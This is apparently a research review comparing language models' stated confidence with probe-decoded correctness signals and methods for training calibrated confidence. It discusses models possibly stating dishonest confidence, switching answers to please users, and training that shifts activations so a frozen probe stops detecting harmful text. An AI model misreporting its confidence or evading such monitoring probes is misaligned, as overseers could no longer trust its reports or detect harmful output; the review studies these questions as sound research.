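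For a correctness probe, the belief would be that the model's answer is right. Such probes meet the accuracy condition reasonably well on data like their training data, but their coherence has had little testing. For instance, if a question has exactly two possible answers, the probe's probabilities for the two should sum to 1. If someone rewords the question without making it harder, the probability should stay about the same, and a probe that relies on the wording would probably fail this test.

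Correctness probes often fail on new tasks, so the evidence that models represent correctness the same way across tasks is weak. But Ying and colleagues' results suggest that such failures don't rule out a common representation. Their truth probes transferred well among five kinds of statement, such as facts and logical inferences, but scored close to chance when a model changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on all of them, so there was a general direction that the separate probes had missed.

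However, steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of statement improved them. The general direction therefore best met the uniformity condition but not the condition of use. There is also little evidence that models use the directions found by correctness probes. The best interventions on confidence changed whether the model answered or abstained, but in those studies confidence was only loosely related to correctness.

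A model's choices offer another way to measure its beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts per case to ask for probabilities, bets and other decisions. They tested whether one number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the others.

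For the most capable models, a single number inferred from their other responses gave the correct ranking in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. A single stated probability kept over 90% of that number's predictive power. In weak models, stated probabilities were much poorer summaries of the inferred belief, and the models made different choices when the same bet was posed in different ways.

These results count against a general claim that models misreport their beliefs. If a capable model's stated probability already predicts its decisions, a probe that disagrees with it may be detecting information that the model doesn't act on. But Smolin and Wilder asked about facts in the world rather than whether the model's own answers were right. Their test also can't establish calibration, because a model can act consistently on a badly wrong probability.

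### Three explanations for a mismatch

Some mismatches can be explained without reference to what the model believes. In the forecasting study, the probe and the stated confidence ranked answers about equally well and differed mainly in scale. In other cases, the model states nearly the same confidence every time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes screening for this before measuring calibration, on the grounds that such a number doesn't measure confidence in individual answers.

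If the probe ranks answers better than both the stated confidence and the output probabilities, and passes the controls described earlier, three explanations remain. The stated confidence could be dishonest, which requires that the model has the estimate, can report it, and states something else. The model could be reporting another quantity, such as its commitment to the answer. Or the signal could be present in the activations but unable to influence what the model states. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

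| Test | Dishonest report | Report of something else | Signal out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any reason to sound confident | Stated confidence moves towards the decoded estimate | Little change | Little change |
| Offer bets or the option to abstain | Choices follow the decoded estimate | Choices may follow the quantity reported | Choices may follow either or neither |
| Edit the decoded estimate in the activations | Choices change, and so does the stated confidence when there is no reason to mislead | Stated confidence changes only if the question clearly asks for this estimate | Stated confidence does not change, however the question is worded |
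| Show examples of accurate reports | The model can report accurately | Reports improve once the examples make the question clear | Reports rank answers no better than before |

The last test has to measure ranking because examples may only correct the scale. In the experiment with logical conclusions, four worked examples raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, mostly by moving the cut-off between YES and NO. They barely improved how well the scores separated valid from invalid conclusions.

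Nothing in Miao and Ungar's experiments points specifically to dishonesty. Their main results on geometry come from a base model, which had learned to predict text and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its confidence. The number it writes may simply be one that often follows such a request. Ying and colleagues' experiment on agreeing with users is closer to a test of dishonesty. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, first on their own and then with a description of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They count a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But an expert's opinion is also evidence, so a model could switch because it had changed its estimate. Having the model bet on the answer, with no benefit from pleasing the user, would help distinguish a lie from a changed estimate.

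The explanation with the most direct support so far is that stated confidence reports something other than what the probe decodes. Kumaran found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is correct. Stated confidence also depends on the form of the question. The model that Mazzaccara and colleagues tested was wrongly certain far more often when it had to give a number than when it could write "might". Unless it misunderstood the request for a number, it can't have reported the same internal estimate accurately in both formats.

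A probe may decode a signal that the model cannot report. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested what a model can report about its activations. They chose a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and labelled sentences by whether their activations were high or low along it. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one. It did best on a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour. Among directions with no clear meaning, it did better on those along which activations varied more. Its accuracy was still well below what an ideal observer could achieve from the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can report on only a small part of their activation space.

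A correctness signal in a direction with little variance might therefore be hard to report, but the experiment did not test such a signal. The model could also have learned the labels from the sentences rather than from its activations. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by replacing an internal state while keeping the text the same. The models' reports depended on the inserted state, which is evidence that some internal states can influence a model's reports about itself. Repeating this experiment with the estimate from a correctness probe would show whether that estimate also influences the reports.

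Further training may also let a model use a signal that it previously could not. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to state calibrated confidence and found that the main change was in how the late layers turned activations into a confidence level. Before training, the model gave many wrong answers high confidence. Afterwards, it gave more of them low confidence without lowering its confidence across all answers. This is consistent with the original model already having some of the necessary information but not using it in its reports.

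## Can a model be trained to state the confidence that a probe reads?

A model can learn to state roughly the confidence that a probe reads, at least on short factual questions. Miao and Ungar matched the two by steering, which requires access to the activations for every question. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, instead fine-tuned models on a probe's scores, so that users can then read the confidence from the text alone. What a model learns depends on the training target, and other researchers train stated confidence on different targets.

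### What each target teaches

The simplest training target is the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the outcome is never a value in between, training has to use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the model states the true probability.

Another way to set the target confidence is to sample several answers to each question and measure how often they agree. This requires no answer key, but it teaches the model to report how consistent it is, even when it is consistently wrong. Using the share of correct answers instead avoids this problem but requires an answer key.

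A model trained to state a probe's score learns to reproduce the probe's estimate, including its errors. Correctness probes are trained on graded answers, so their scores also depend on an answer key.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained on the outcome with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a certain answer. Their method, RLCR, subtracts a Brier penalty. If the model states confidence q, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

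reward = c − (q − c)².

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest when q = p. With p = 0.7, the average score is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.45 for stating 0.9 and 0.40 for stating 1. A model that states its confidence accurately scores p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

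The Brier penalty alone would not encourage right answers, since a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. A logarithmic penalty has this problem even when the reward includes correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, has a reward of 0.

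Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness, and the ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the change in reward reduced the ECE more than the analysis did. Without the analysis, the ECE was 0.09, while adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

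On six other sets of questions, the model's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well as on HotpotQA (AUROC 0.68, compared with 0.69), but it was less well calibrated, with the ECE rising to 0.21. Training on mathematics transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.25 on other tasks.

RLCR's stated confidence also beat a linear probe on the correctness-only model. The probe had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on the other tasks, but it read only the last layer, and other studies have found better signals in middle layers.

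### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining correctness and calibration in one reward reduces accuracy. In its method, DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Correctness determines the update for the reasoning and answer tokens, and the error in the stated confidence determines the update for the confidence tokens. Both updates change the same weights, so the separation is incomplete.

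The target confidence for an attempt is halfway between its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% accuracy when trained with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR. Calibration was similar, with ECEs of 0.128 and 0.139. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE doubled to 0.258. But four of the five tests have only 30 to 45 questions each, and DCPO's lead of 8.8 percentage points over RLCR on one of them amounts to fewer than three questions. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with RLCR on mathematics (72.7% against 72.9%), so whether RLCR lowers accuracy may depend on the model or the training settings.

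The theoretical case for a conflict is also incomplete. The proof assumes that accuracy stays fixed while an overconfident model's calibration error is reduced, so the only remedy is to lower confidence. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, and under the proof's assumptions, average confidence then rises by no more than accuracy does.

DCPO also scores confidence by its absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. In the example with six right answers out of eight, a model that can't distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones minimizes this error by stating 0.875, the more common target, although only 75% of its attempts are right. Ma and colleagues trained and tested DCPO on mathematics, and separately on programming, so their results provide little evidence about transfer to new kinds of task.

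### A failed prediction and a later rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, to state how reliably it answers a question. Before training, 97.7% of the model's stated confidences were close to the maximum. Their AUROC was 0.554, compared with 0.837 for a probe at a middle layer. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set each question's target confidence by the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this target self-consistency, but it measures how many answers are correct rather than how many agree with each other.

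Cacioli predicted in the pre-registration that fine-tuning on these targets would raise the AUROC on new questions. As planned, the training set included only questions for which the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. The AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the pre-registered rules required stopping. Cacioli blames the filter. The model had answered 963 of the 1,107 remaining questions correctly all ten times, so it could fit most of the training data by always stating 95% confidence.

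Cacioli then repeated the method without the filter. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501. However, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. About 22% of the answers with 5% confidence were right, as were 77% of those with 95%, so both levels were about 17 percentage points too extreme. Accuracy was 49.7%, as low as with the filter, so training on wrong answers probably did not cause the drop in accuracy.

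The rescue is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who changes the method after seeing the results can keep trying until something works. Cacioli reports a single change with a clear reason, and the improvement was too large to be explained by chance variation in the test questions. But the result comes from one model and one training run, and the failed attempt had used the same test questions. The signal also transferred weakly to MMLU, where the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

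### Training on a probe's scores

Xi and colleagues provide separate evidence that training on the share of right answers can help, and compare it with other targets. They used trivia questions to fit a linear probe to Qwen3-14B's activations just before its final answer. On new trivia questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

Xi and colleagues then sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's score. For example, one response wrongly named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85, which they changed to 66. They used another model to remove responses whose wording didn't fit the new number, then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited responses.

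The table compares results on trivia and three other sets of factual questions. It includes *ConfTuner* (2025), a method that trains on the outcome by applying a Brier penalty to the model's probabilities for the confidence levels.

| Stated confidence of Qwen3-14B | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
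| Original, recalibrated on trivia | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on share of right answers | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Trained on outcome (*ConfTuner*) | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on probe's score | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on probe's average score per question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

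Training on a probe gave the best calibration on the other sets, but training on the outcome gave the best ranking there and a slightly better Brier score (0.136 against 0.141). The outcome result comes from a single run, so neither target has a clear overall advantage.

The probe's score was a better target than the share of right answers, even though that share estimates the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the ranking from one target with the numerical values from the other. The ECE on the other sets was 0.145 with the probe's ranking and the share's values, and 0.233 with the share's ranking and the probe's values, so the ranking mattered more. They argue that the model can learn the pattern behind the probe's score because that score depends only on the activations. In their view, the share of right answers also varies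 for reasons that the activations do not reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation.

The probe mostly distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65, which may be why replacing individual scores with an average for each question did no harm. The method also can't correct consistent misconceptions. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, the model chose some wrong answers regardless of the order of the options. Every confidence signal remained high for these answers, including the probe's, which averaged 0.67.

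### Predicting the later estimate before the answer

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also trained on a probe's scores, but without changing what the model says. To get the probe's more accurate post-answer estimate of correctness without generating an answer, Kale trained a separate linear predictor to match it from the model's pre-answer activations.

Kale tested five open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence improved only modestly after they had answered. On mathematics, for example, the ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.28 and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.62. The next table gives the average AUROCs for the probes and the new predictor.

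| | Probe before answer | Distilled predictor before answer | Probe after answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the predictor closed 53% to 72% of the gap between the two probes. Kale reports 32% to 66%, perhaps because of a different averaging method. On facts, the ECE was 0.161 for the earlier probe, 0.133 for the predictor and 0.104 for the later probe.

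It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the later activations, because the predictor used ridge regression and the earlier probe used logistic regression. In a smaller comparison where both used logistic regression, the predictor had a worse ECE than the earlier probe on facts (0.183 against 0.156) and mathematics (0.297 against 0.275). Kale also reports that the predictor beats an earlier probe when each is trained on as few as 25 examples, but the later probe that supplied the predictor's targets was trained on about 1,000 graded answers. The predictor worked on new datasets within a domain, but Kale found no consistent benefit across domains, such as from facts to mathematics.

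### Access to a signal or a new predictor?

A model that states better confidence after training may have learned to use an estimate already in its activations, or it may have learned a new way to predict which answers are wrong, as an outside classifier could. Damani and colleagues' results show that much of the improvement doesn't require access to the answering model's activations. They trained a separate copy of the base model to judge answers from the text alone. Its AUROC was close to RLCR's on HotpotQA (0.66 against 0.69) and higher on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67). On tasks outside HotpotQA, the copy scored only 0.58 against RLCR's 0.68. RLCR's advantage there could come from access to an internal signal or from a training method that generalises better.

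Xi and colleagues compared their trained models with a classifier that used the response's length, signs of hesitation, token probabilities and original stated confidence. On the other factual sets, the classifier's AUROC was 0.697, compared with 0.783 for the model trained on the probe's scores. The model had therefore learned something beyond these features, but the comparison did not include a classifier that used the question's wording.

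One useful test would be to train a model to state the scores of a probe on a different model. If it learned these as well as it learned scores from its own activations, it would probably be learning how difficult questions are in general. A more decisive test would be to change the original signal in the trained model's activations. If training had connected that signal to the report, the stated confidence should move to the value the probe now reads. It should move much less if the model had learned a new predictor instead. None of these studies ran either test.

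### What training does to the probe

Training a model's stated confidence to match a probe's scores makes the probe less useful as a check on the model's honesty, because the two will then agree whether or not the model is reporting an internal estimate.

The probe can also stop working if it reads the model being trained, because training can improve the score it gives by shifting the model's activations without changing the behaviour the probe is meant to measure. Xi and colleagues avoided this by taking all the scores from the original model before training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) similarly applies the probe to a frozen copy of the model during reinforcement learning.

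The direct evidence on this risk comes from probes for harmful or toxic text. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training shifted the activations across a frozen probe's boundary, so the probe no longer detected harmful text. Probes refitted during training still detected the signal, though their directions turned by up to about 90 degrees. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that new probes recovered high accuracy after training. When the training used pairs of preferred and rejected responses, toxicity stayed easier to detect if the training signal came from a probe rather than a text classifier. Supervised fine-tuning did not show this advantage.

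The closest evidence on correctness comes from the mathematics experiment described earlier, in which Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO. A new probe ranked answers slightly better on the trained model than on the original. Training on outcomes therefore did not make correctness harder to read, though this doesn't show what training against a correctness probe would do. Ma and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning distorts a model's internal representations, because a classifier fitted after training predicted correctness poorly. But their classifier used only token probabilities, so its poor performance is weak evidence about the activations.
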